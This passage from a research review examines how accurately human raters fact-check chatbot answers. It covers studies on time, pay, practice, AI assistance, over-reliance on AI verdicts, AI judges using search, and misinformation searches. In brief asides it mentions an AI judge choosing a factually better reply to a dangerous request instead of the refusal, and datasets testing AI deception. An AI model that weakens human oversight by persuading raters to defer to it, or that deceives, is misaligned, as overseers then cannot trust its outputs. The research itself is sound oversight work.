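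Raters given the same evidence may still disagree about what it means. For *AmbiFC* (2021), raters judged claims against sections of Wikipedia and were told not to use anything else. They agreed completely on 63,201 judging tasks. In 6,248 others, some thought the section supported the claim and others thought it refuted it. More than 31,000 further disagreements were between a definite verdict and a neutral one. Some of these must have been careless mistakes, but claims can also be ambiguous, and then more searching won't produce a single correct label. The researchers used a statistical method to combine the judgements and dropped the 5% of items with the most uncertain labels. Dropping uncertain items makes the reference labels more reliable, but the remaining set is easier than ordinary rating work.

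In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the ambiguity by choosing tasks with clear right and wrong answers. In one task, a model had to write a maths problem that met a list of requirements. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled 900 complete answers, taking about six minutes per answer, and a second person verified each label. The researchers then asked experts to repeat the work on a sample, which showed how often careful people still miss errors.

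The experts missed 18% of the faulty maths problems written by GPT-4, a leading model of the time. They also missed 5% of its faulty answers in a fact-verification task and 14% in a task about whether a question could be answered. For the weaker Llama 2, they missed between 0% and 3%. Each GPT-4 sample contained only about 22 faulty answers, so the 18% represents four missed errors. The difference between the two models is therefore uncertain, but it fits the idea that better models make errors that are harder to see. If that is true, reference labels will become less reliable as chatbots improve, unless checkers spend more time on them.

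Faulty reference labels can distort a comparison in either direction. If the careful checkers miss the same errors as the ordinary raters, the raters look more accurate than they are. The raters look less accurate than they are if the careful checkers report errors that don't exist, because the study counts the raters' correct judgements as misses. The researchers' figure of 24.6% for assertive answers could be wrong in either direction, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to match the raters' 2.2%.

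### Sorting judgements by time

Some studies record how long each judgement took, so researchers can compare quick and slow judgements by similar people. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a motion. Sometimes the lawyers compared two answers, which produced preference labels, and sometimes they scored answers against a checklist. The researchers had told the AI model to write at three levels of quality, so the reference label for each pair marked the answer meant to be better.

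The lawyers preferred the intended answer in 66.9% of comparisons. When the researchers split the judgements at the median time, the figure was 64.9% for the faster group and 70.8% for the slower one. The slower comparisons were somewhat more accurate by this standard, but the six-point difference is small, and both figures fall inside the 95% confidence interval for all the comparisons (62.2% to 71.5%). Checklist scores barely differed, giving the intended order 53.7% of the time in the faster group and 54.4% in the slower one.

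The two groups may not have contained equal numbers of comparisons. The overall result is closer to the faster group's, as it would be if the researchers had used one median time for both kinds of judgement. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist score took 4.7, so most comparisons would count as fast. The slower group's higher figure would then be based on a smaller number of unusually long comparisons.

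Time spent is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone checked. A lawyer may take ten minutes because they are verifying a citation, because the document is long or because they were interrupted. Some recorded times in this study were far too long to be continuous work (the longest was 3,244 minutes, or more than two days). The pairs also differed in difficulty. People tend to spend longer on close decisions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, and this could hide a benefit from taking more time.

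The lawyers who worked slowly may also have differed in seniority from those who worked fast. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the intended answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. If the more senior lawyers worked faster, seniority would explain some of the apparent effect of time. The result also raises doubt about the reference labels, since it would be strange if decades of practice made lawyers worse at recognising good legal work.

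One possible explanation is length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer meant to be better was also the longer one. To test the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The share choosing the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers favoured length itself. But a higher score in the slower group could reflect a stronger preference for long answers rather than better judgement.

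The reference labels in this study also measured general quality, and a lawyer could choose the intended answer without checking any facts. The six-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how much fact-checking improves preference labels. To separate the effect of time from differences between people and tasks, researchers have to control how much time raters get, as a rater experiment at Google DeepMind did.

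## An experiment on time, pay, practice and AI help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how raters' working conditions affected their accuracy (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They paid online raters to fact-check single sentences from chatbot answers. Some raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, and others saw information from an AI fact-checker. The researchers later repeated parts of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice.

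The researchers set each session at an hour but let raters decide how long to spend on each sentence. The study therefore shows how pay, help and practice changed both speed and accuracy, but not how accurate the same raters would be if they had to spend two or five minutes on each sentence.

The results are closest to $q$ in the earlier model, the chance that a rater recognises a false claim once they check it. The match is loose because the study's main measure is label accuracy, which also falls when raters wrongly reject true sentences. The results are not about preference labels, since no rater compared two answers.

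### The sentences, the raters and the AI checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the app Bard. In one example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and raters had to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters saw the rest of the answer too, so they could tell that the elements were phosphorus and nitrogen.

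Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought contained nothing to check. They also reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate. They used sentences instead of whole answers because it was easier to collect trustworthy reference labels for sentences. The raters' job was also easier than ordinary rating work, since they didn't have to decide which of an answer's many claims to look up.

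The ordinary raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. After a short tutorial and a quiz, raters researched each sentence online and labeled it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. The researchers counted unsupported and disputed sentences as inaccurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate, and an opinion counted as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. The researchers instructed raters to put quality ahead of quantity.

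The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations from the results, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs with formatting faults and took the most common verdict from the remaining runs, about 33 on average. The AI's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that gave that verdict, which could range from 50% to 100% because there were two possible verdicts.

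### Raters working alone

In the first wave, raters without AI help judged all 1,918 sentences, and each sentence received 5.32 ratings on average. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI checker.

The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of the majority label, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix, a gap of about 79 sentences. A likely reason is that the researchers capped the number of ratings per sentence to compare this wave fairly with a later one, and a majority of fewer raters is usually less accurate. The main text's rule for ties could also matter, because it counts every tie as a verdict of "inaccurate", which is wrong whenever the sentence is true. The appendix also has a stricter rule for ratings of "nothing to check", but that should lower its figure. On either figure, the majority of raters was less accurate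 than the AI.

Both figures are also lower than they would be if raters made their mistakes independently. Five independent raters, each right 75.1% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, as the crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did with assertive answers.

### A bonus for accuracy

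For the experiments on pay and AI help, the researchers used the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. Their main analysis covers the 280 of these on which confidence was 62% or lower. These "hard sentences" were also hard for people. A new group of unaided raters judged them correctly 67.3% of the time.

Another group could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. Raters offered the bonus worked more slowly, but their accuracy on the hard sentences was only 68.9%. The difference of 1.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = .302). The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8, so the study can't rule out a useful effect.

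The bonus did seem to help on hard sentences that the AI had got wrong. Accuracy on these rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just significant (p = .049). Judging from the overall figures, accuracy on the other hard sentences fell slightly, from 71.3% to about 70%. Perhaps the bonus made raters more persistent where the evidence was confusing, and persistence made little difference elsewhere. But chance is also a reasonable explanation, because the result is so close to the usual cut-off and the study made many comparisons.

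The design of the bonus makes the slower pace hard to interpret. Suppose a rater has a 70% chance of judging each sentence correctly, no matter how long they spend on it. Their chance of reaching 80% accuracy is about 24% if they judge 20 sentences in the hour, but about 42% if they judge only six, because luck matters more in a small sample. Mediocre raters therefore had a reason to slow down even if they did no extra checking. A bonus for each correct verdict on a set number of sentences would have been a cleaner test of whether paying raters more makes them more careful.

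### Ten ways to rate a hard sentence

The researchers compared unaided raters with nine other groups, which saw different parts of the AI checker's output. One group saw only the search results. Another saw the search results plus verbatim quotations that the AI had selected from the websites. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This is a simple form of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

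The table gives the main results for the hard sentences. The AI's own verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
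| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with quotations improved overall accuracy significantly (p = .023). The six groups that saw reasoning, verdicts or confidence all did slightly better than unaided raters, but by amounts that chance could explain. The quotations seem to account for the difference between the two simplest forms of help, search results with and without quotations. Quotations show raters the relevant passage, so they don't have to open pages to find it.

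The result for quotations is promising but uncertain. With nine comparisons against the same unaided group, the chance that at least one would reach p = .023 by luck would be roughly one in five if the comparisons were independent. Raters who saw quotations did significantly better than those who saw two opposing outputs or a verdict with a confidence score, but not than the other assisted groups. When the researchers repeated the test with a bonus, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that was no longer significant.

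Every form of AI help also lengthened the task, because raters read the AI's material as well as doing at least some of their own research. The help may have improved accuracy partly by making raters spend longer on each sentence, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the value of the information.

The opposing outputs were the longest form of help, with about twice as much text as the next longest. Raters who saw them did no better than unaided raters when the AI's main verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, so many may have ignored the material. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and one trained to do so might help more.

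### Over-reliance

Raters over-rely on an AI assistant when they follow its wrong verdict but would have done better alone. It isn't visible in a single judgement, because a rater who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake unaided. Jain and colleagues therefore compared raters who saw the AI's output with raters who did not, using the hard sentences that the AI had got wrong.

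On those sentences, unaided raters were right 61.4% of the time, compared with about 45% for raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this drop, although the score was fairly reliable and was low for all these sentences. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse than unaided raters. Those who saw only the verdict did worse too, but not significantly.

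Raters can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by rejecting help that is correct. Even with the reasoning and a correct verdict in front of them, raters reached only 86%. They were not simply copying the AI. They followed it often enough to gain when it was right and lose when it was wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out:

$$0.605 \times 14.7 - 0.395 \times 16.4 \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

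The first term is the gain on sentences where the AI was right, and the second is the loss on sentences where it was wrong. For quotations alone, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.8 points on the first group and 1 point on the second. Quotations helped less than verdicts when the AI was right, but caused no loss when it was wrong.

Raters probably over-rely on a finished argument because testing it takes almost as much work as checking the sentence from scratch. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person involved. Raters over-relied on the AI even though its output appeared in a box with a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict carried a note that it might be wrong. Even with the bonus on offer,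 raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong.

When the AI provides only quotations, the rater judges whether they support the claim. Suppose the AI is checking the claim that Britain bought the Suez Canal shares in 1882. It finds a passage that gives the year as 1875, but it confuses the purchase with the 1882 occupation of Egypt and calls the claim accurate. A rater who sees only the passage will probably notice the conflict, but may miss it after also reading a fluent explanation of why 1882 is correct.

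This example also shows a weakness in the measure. The researchers classed help as wrong when the AI's final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it found were sound. Raters who saw only quotations may have done well on those sentences because they had good evidence, rather than because they were sceptical of bad evidence. To find out, the researchers would need to show people misleading quotations and see how many they reject.

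The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters kept responding as they did on the hard sentences, showing them the AI's full reasoning and verdict would produce more correct labels than showing them quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The study offers some support for this, since certain other forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the raters it helped, so using its verdict directly was better than showing it to them.

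### Practice

In the later wave, one group worked unaided, one saw quotations and two saw fuller output. The groups averaged 471 people, who each judged about 28 sentences. Individual accuracy without help was 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. This increase of 7.6 points is larger than the gain from quotations and much larger than the gain from the bonus.

Raters had also slowed down, from 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave to 13.0 in the later one, or from about 2.4 minutes per sentence to 4.6. The later rate is an average over all four groups, three of which had AI help. AI help made the task take longer in the earlier experiments, so the unaided raters may have worked faster than 13.0 an hour, but the average doesn't show by how much.

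The effects of extra time and practice therefore can't be separated. Raters may have learned where to search and which sources to trust, or they may have only searched for longer. Those who kept accepting fact-checking work may also have been better at it or more conscientious from the start. Comparing new and experienced raters who were recruited in the same week and worked at the same pace would distinguish these possibilities.

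If sentence accuracy were a fair guide to $q$, only part of the improvement would carry over to preference labels. In the earlier model, if a rater checks five of ten claims and chooses the correct answer 40% of the time after missing the error, a 7.6-point rise in $q$ increases label accuracy by about 2.3 points. The gain is smaller because skill matters only for the claims the rater checks, and the rater would sometimes have chosen the correct answer even after missing the error.

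Quotations no longer made a significant difference in the later wave. Unaided raters now judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly, slightly more than the 73.3% that less practised raters had managed with quotations. These raters may have learned to find similar passages themselves. The fullest form of help, which included quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, had been roughly neutral before but now reduced accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004).

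The change fits the idea that raters rely too much on the assistant. An assistant that is right 60.5% of the time is less useful to a rater who is right 74.1% of the time than to one who is right 67.3% of the time, and following it lowers the better rater's accuracy more. Developers who test an assistant on new recruits could therefore misjudge its effect on experienced raters.

### Deciding which sentences people should check

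An earlier post by members of the same team, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, describes two ways to combine people with AI. Developers can give raters an AI assistant, or they can have people and AI rate separately and choose whose label to use for each item. The second method can be more accurate than either people or AI alone if developers can predict which items people are likely to rate better.

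Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority label from human raters. People therefore supplied the labels for the 280 hard sentences, about 15% of the total, and the AI supplied the other 1,638.

The AI was right on about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences (87.7%) but only about 169 of the hard ones, so it was right on about 1,513 of the rest. In the first wave, the majority of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of the hard sentences, or about 200. Combining the raters' labels for the hard sentences with the AI's labels for the rest gives about 1,713 correct labels, or 89.3%. Routing therefore corrected about 30 more of the AI's labels than it made wrong.

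The researchers then collected new ratings from people who saw the AI's quotations. The majority label was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, or about 237. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct labels gives 1,750, or 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% allowing for rounding.

The quotations may not explain all of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. For the new ratings, the researchers invited everyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so many of these raters had more practice than those in the first wave. The later wave gives a fairer comparison because its unaided and assisted groups came from the same pool of practised raters.

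| Raters who labelled the hard sentences | Majority label accuracy on them | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Later wave, no help | About 78% (implied) | 90.3% |
| Later wave, quotations | About 80% (implied) | 90.5% |

Within the later wave, quotations added only 0.2 points. Practice and extra time, without quotations, accounted for half of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. It is unclear why the follow-up raters did better than the later raters who had the same help.

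The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which may have made the gain look larger than it would be on others. Any threshold below 74% would still have beaten the AI alone, and the later wave produced a similar gain with new human ratings. But that wave reused the same sentences and AI confidence scores, so a test on new sentences would be more convincing.

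Routing also doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. The AI's verdict differed from the reference label on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that were never sent to a person. When the other sentences were routed to unaided raters in the first wave, these mistakes made up about 60% of the remaining errors. To catch them, developers would need people to check a sample of the AI's confident verdicts too.

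Some of those 125 may be errors in the reference labels. Nahum and colleagues found that when language models confidently disagreed with an existing label, the label was usually wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), a paper on AI answers about the news, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and human experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or had identified a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. If the same thing happened in the DeepMind study, the AI's true accuracy was higher than 87.7%, and the benefit of routing could be larger or smaller than it appears.

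### Newer AI checkers

Gemini 1.5 Pro and the chatbots that wrote the sentences are now several generations old, but newer chatbots' answers still need fact-checking. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 that tests how faithfully models summarise a given document. Among the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, the rate of hallucinations, or unsupported statements, ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. It is harder to say whether ordinary raters can still correct the AI systems that check such answers.

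Sending the sentences an AI checker was least sure about to the first wave's unaided raters would stop helping once the checker was right on more than 71.3% of those sentences, and newer checkers may well be that accurate. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on whether claims were supported matched one person's labels on 90.2% of a sample and another person's on 95.0% of a different sample. These figures aren't directly comparable with 87.7%, because the claims were different and most of the labels came from one person working alone.

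*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a study that Jain also led, reports a more direct test. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and online raters the same questions from nine datasets, two of which tested factual knowledge. On questions from FACTS Search, the raters' majority answer was right 69.4% of the time and the AI's answer 86.7%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the raters' majority answer was right 81.7% of the time and the AI's 98.3%. The researchers left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing test because the AI had made too few mistakes for people to correct.

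Across the other eight datasets, routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. Unlike the earlier study, this one chose its thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another, so its estimate is less likely to be too high.

The small gain doesn't show that routing has stopped working for factual claims. The datasets included difficult science questions and tests of whether an AI was being deceptive, and on the deception tests the AI's confidence contained no useful information. The raters were laypeople who answered questions instead of checking existing sentences, and specialists might have been right more often where the AI was wrong. The researchers also estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one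 it found.

Their results on AI help are more like the earlier ones. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But raters gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although on average these raters did no worse than they would have alone. Raters also tended to settle on the first of the two answers, even when the second was correct.

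## Other experiments on searching, explanations and checking tools

Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences, so their results don't show how often better checking would change a choice between two answers. A direct test would have raters compare the same pairs of answers with and without web search, or with two minutes and then ten, and count how many preferences changed. No such experiment with human raters is known, although one could exist in a developer's internal records or a little-known paper. The closest published work either changes too many things at once or addresses a slightly different question.

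### Near misses on preference pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares labels from the same raters under three sets of working conditions. In the simplest, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw AI-written notes on the task, including what a good answer should contain. Under the full protocol, they had to use a search engine for tasks involving fact-checking, and they could also consult leading chatbots and have an AI model run code. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. The starting score of 71.0 rose to 71.4 with the simplest labels, 72.1 with the notes and 74.2 with the full protocol.

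The large gain from the full protocol fits the idea that checking improves preference labels. But search was only one of the tools the protocol added, and the benchmarks also cover maths, code and safety. Raters labelled different pairs under each set of conditions so that they couldn't rely on memory, which makes it impossible to count how many preferences changed. Before the relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points, which is more than the gain from the simplest labels but much less than the gain from the full protocol.

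In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) paid American online workers to choose between ChatGPT answers. After choosing, some participants had to say whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The pairs of answers were the same with and without this question. In two experiments, participants chose between an ordinary answer and a copy that showed true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. They chose the ordinary answer 60% of the time without the truth question and 51% with it. In two other experiments, participants chose between a confident false answer and an admission that ChatGPT might not know. They chose the false answer 69.6% of the time without the question and 68.3% with it.

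The nine-point shift suggests that people value help with facts more when they expect to be tested. But participants couldn't revise a choice after the question, so it mainly influenced later pairs in a series of five. Each experiment also had different participants. The preference for false answers is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that checking will fix preference labels. The instructions said that one answer contained false information, and most people chose it anyway. They had no use for the information and spent only about three minutes on the whole task, so they may have cared less than a real user would. Still, a rater who finds an error may not reject the answer that contains it unless the instructions put correctness first.

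### AI judges with and without search

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports the missing experiment for AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of human raters. The judges compared the same pairs of answers with and without tools for searching the web and running code.

One of their datasets closely resembles the Suez example. For each of 100 prompts, a small OpenAI model wrote two answers of about five or eight sentences. The researchers inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer and tried to keep its style unchanged. They also corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. The fact-checking tool then split each answer into claims and ran up to three searches per claim. A language model compared the claims with the search results, and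 a final step used all the findings to choose between the answers.

The table shows how often the judges chose the correct or more accurate answer. The detailed instructions told the judge, among other things, to write its own answer before comparing the two.

| Task | AI judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
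| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |
| Maths problems (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple instructions | 75% | 93% |
| Maths problems (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 88% | 93% |

On factual answers, searching helped the judge with simple instructions far more than the judge with detailed ones. Detailed instructions alone raised accuracy by 15 points, and search then added only two. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same kinds of tools, including search, but no procedure for using them, its accuracy did not noticeably improve.

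Tools sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with detailed instructions did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, where the best judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. On general conversation and safety tasks, the loss was at most about two points, partly because the system usually did not use its tools. The researchers inspected 30 mistakes on these tasks and traced nine to the wrong choice of tool. In some cases the judge fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the refusal.

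These results are only indirect evidence about people, because AI judges make mistakes for different reasons. On the programming tasks, the judges did worse than chance without tools, possibly because GPT-4 had written the faulty solutions and they favoured text like their own. Human raters have no such reason to prefer GPT-4's code. The software also checked answers claim by claim, whereas a person with a search engine may tire and stop after looking up one date. But an experienced person may recognise an unreliable website, while this system had no separate check on the quality of what it found.

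Findeis and colleagues collected only one set of human judgements of the factual pairs. Three people called 18% of the pairs a tie on average. When they did choose, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time, or about 63% of the time counting ties. The researchers suggest that limited time and fatigue may have hurt people's performance.

These figures give a rough value for one quantity in the earlier model, the chance that a rater finds an error. Breaking ties at random would give a label accuracy of about 72%. The answers in each pair were similar in style, so a rater who missed the errors would choose correctly about half the time. This implies that raters noticed an error in about 44% of pairs. The true figure could be higher or lower, because raters may have preferred an answer for other reasons, and a pair with three errors gives them more chances to notice one than a pair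 with one error.

### Passages, explanations or both

Experiments on how people use checking tools mostly concern single claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of help in the summer of 2023, using a now-obsolete version of ChatGPT. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. That makes 1,600 judgements, although the paper reports 1,500.

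The claims were based on Wikipedia and written to fool people. Checking each one required at least two sentences from the encyclopedia. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. Half of the claims were false.

One group saw only the claims. Each other group also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one for and one against the claim. Using the same passages, ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

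| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | About 69% (implied) | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | About 77% (implied) | 87% | 43% |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with passages as with explanations, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 minute with explanations. The ten passages came to about 1,900 words, so people must have skimmed them.

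The explanations saved time, but wrong ones made people less accurate. People who read a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who judged the same kind of claim without help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. People who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a burial false and then gave facts that supported it. A newer model that contradicted itself less often would give raters fewer such clues.

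People who read ChatGPT's explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate than people who read passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations lead to more correct judgements than passages if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, close to the 74% implied by the Google DeepMind results. As in the DeepMind study, giving people evidence without a verdict was safer. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were correct 78% of the time, more often than the judgements of the people who read them.

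Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People in that group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read some of the passages, but they were still right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination was no better than passages alone. The experiment was too small to settle this, because individual accuracy varied so much that, with groups of 16, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The implied difference was about 4.

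Showing people explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they lost most of the benefit of a correct verdict because they had to work out which side was right. ChatGPT sometimes fabricated a fact to support the wrong side. For example, its explanation for the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins as a baseball manager repeated that ranking as fact, while its opposing explanation correctly put him fifth.

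Some mistakes came from the search rather than the reader. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy was 68%, compared with 80% when it was all there, and people who relied on the passages also did worse.

Judgements that took longer were hardly more accurate overall (correlation 0.10). Among people who saw a single explanation, slower judgements tended to be less accurate (correlation -0.54). As with the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, the timings can't separate the effect of taking longer from the difficulty of the item.

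### How the form of an answer affects checking time

Some answers take much longer to verify than others, even with the sources attached. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how long people needed to decide whether the cited passages supported everything in a sentence. Thirty-one online workers who had passed a screening test judged answers to 480 questions, including medical questions and ordinary Google searches. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers compared each person's times with their own average for quoted answers.

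About 82% of the words in the quoted answers came directly from the sources. People took over 40% longer to check a sentence when an AI model had reworded these answers, and up to three times as long when GPT-4 had written the answers without sources and separate software had added citations afterwards. Readers checking a quotation only have to confirm that the writer hasn't taken it out of context, but with a paraphrase they also have to check whether the meaning has changed.

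Sentences with added citations took longer to check than quoted sentences, partly because they had more citations to read, an average of 3.1 each compared with 1.2. But Gemini's answers had only one citation per cited sentence, and those sentences also took longer to check than quoted ones.

People tended to rate the slower, freer answers as more useful, but they did so without checking whether the answers were correct. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts and left the reader to compare them, while a freer answer said no and gave each director's name and nationality. Freer answers also had less complete citations. The citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences in the GPT-4 answers and 15% of those in the Gemini answers, which the researchers collected in August and September 2024.

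The extra time per claim makes labels less accurate if raters' total time is fixed. In the earlier worked example, a rater who checks five of ten claims produces a correct label 64% of the time. If each claim takes 40% longer, the same rater can check only about 3.6 claims, and label accuracy falls to 57%. If each claim takes three times as long, label accuracy falls to 48%. A rater who spends equal time on a quoted answer and a paraphrased one would also check less of the paraphrased answer, which favours it.

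These timings understate the work of ordinary fact-checking, since the workers already had the relevant passages. They also cover only checking whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A worker could quickly verify an accurate quotation from an unreliable website even if the quoted claim was false.

Citations can also make people more trusting. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's statements about a dataset to the data behind them. People tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. The higher ratings were appropriate because the statements were correct, but people could have given them without looking at the data.

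### When searching makes people believe false news

A search helps only if it turns up good evidence. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to provide the reference labels. In all five experiments, searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles.

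In the first experiment, people who were encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true than people who were not, an increase of about a fifth. The articles were less than two days old, so fact-checks might not have appeared yet. But in another experiment, with false articles three to six months old, searching increased belief by 6.6 points. The increase was 6.7 points for false articles about COVID-19, a subject that reliable news outlets covered heavily.

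In another experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article, were encouraged to search, and then judged it again. A direct test on preference pairs would need the same before-and-after design. Of the people who had correctly called the article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false or misleading. No comparison group judged the article twice without searching, so some people may have changed their minds just because they looked again. The experiment with separate groups avoids this problem and found an effect of similar size.

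Whether a search does more good than harm depends partly on how well people judge without one. Suppose a share $u$ of raters would correctly reject a false claim without searching. If searching corrects a share $g$ of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones, the share of correct verdicts changes by

$$g(1-u) - hu$$

With $g=0.058$ and $h=0.176$, searching lowers accuracy whenever more than about 25% of raters would have been right without it. The calculation leaves out people who were undecided at first, but more of them also moved to the wrong verdict than to the right one. A bad search can reduce accuracy most for raters with good judgement, because more of their initial verdicts are correct.

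Aslett and colleagues attribute the harm partly to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Low-quality publishers copy one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for one of those phrases may find several websites that agree with the article and none that contradict it. In the last experiment, software recorded the Google results that participants saw, and the harm was concentrated among people who got lower-quality results. The researchers did not assign those results at random, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

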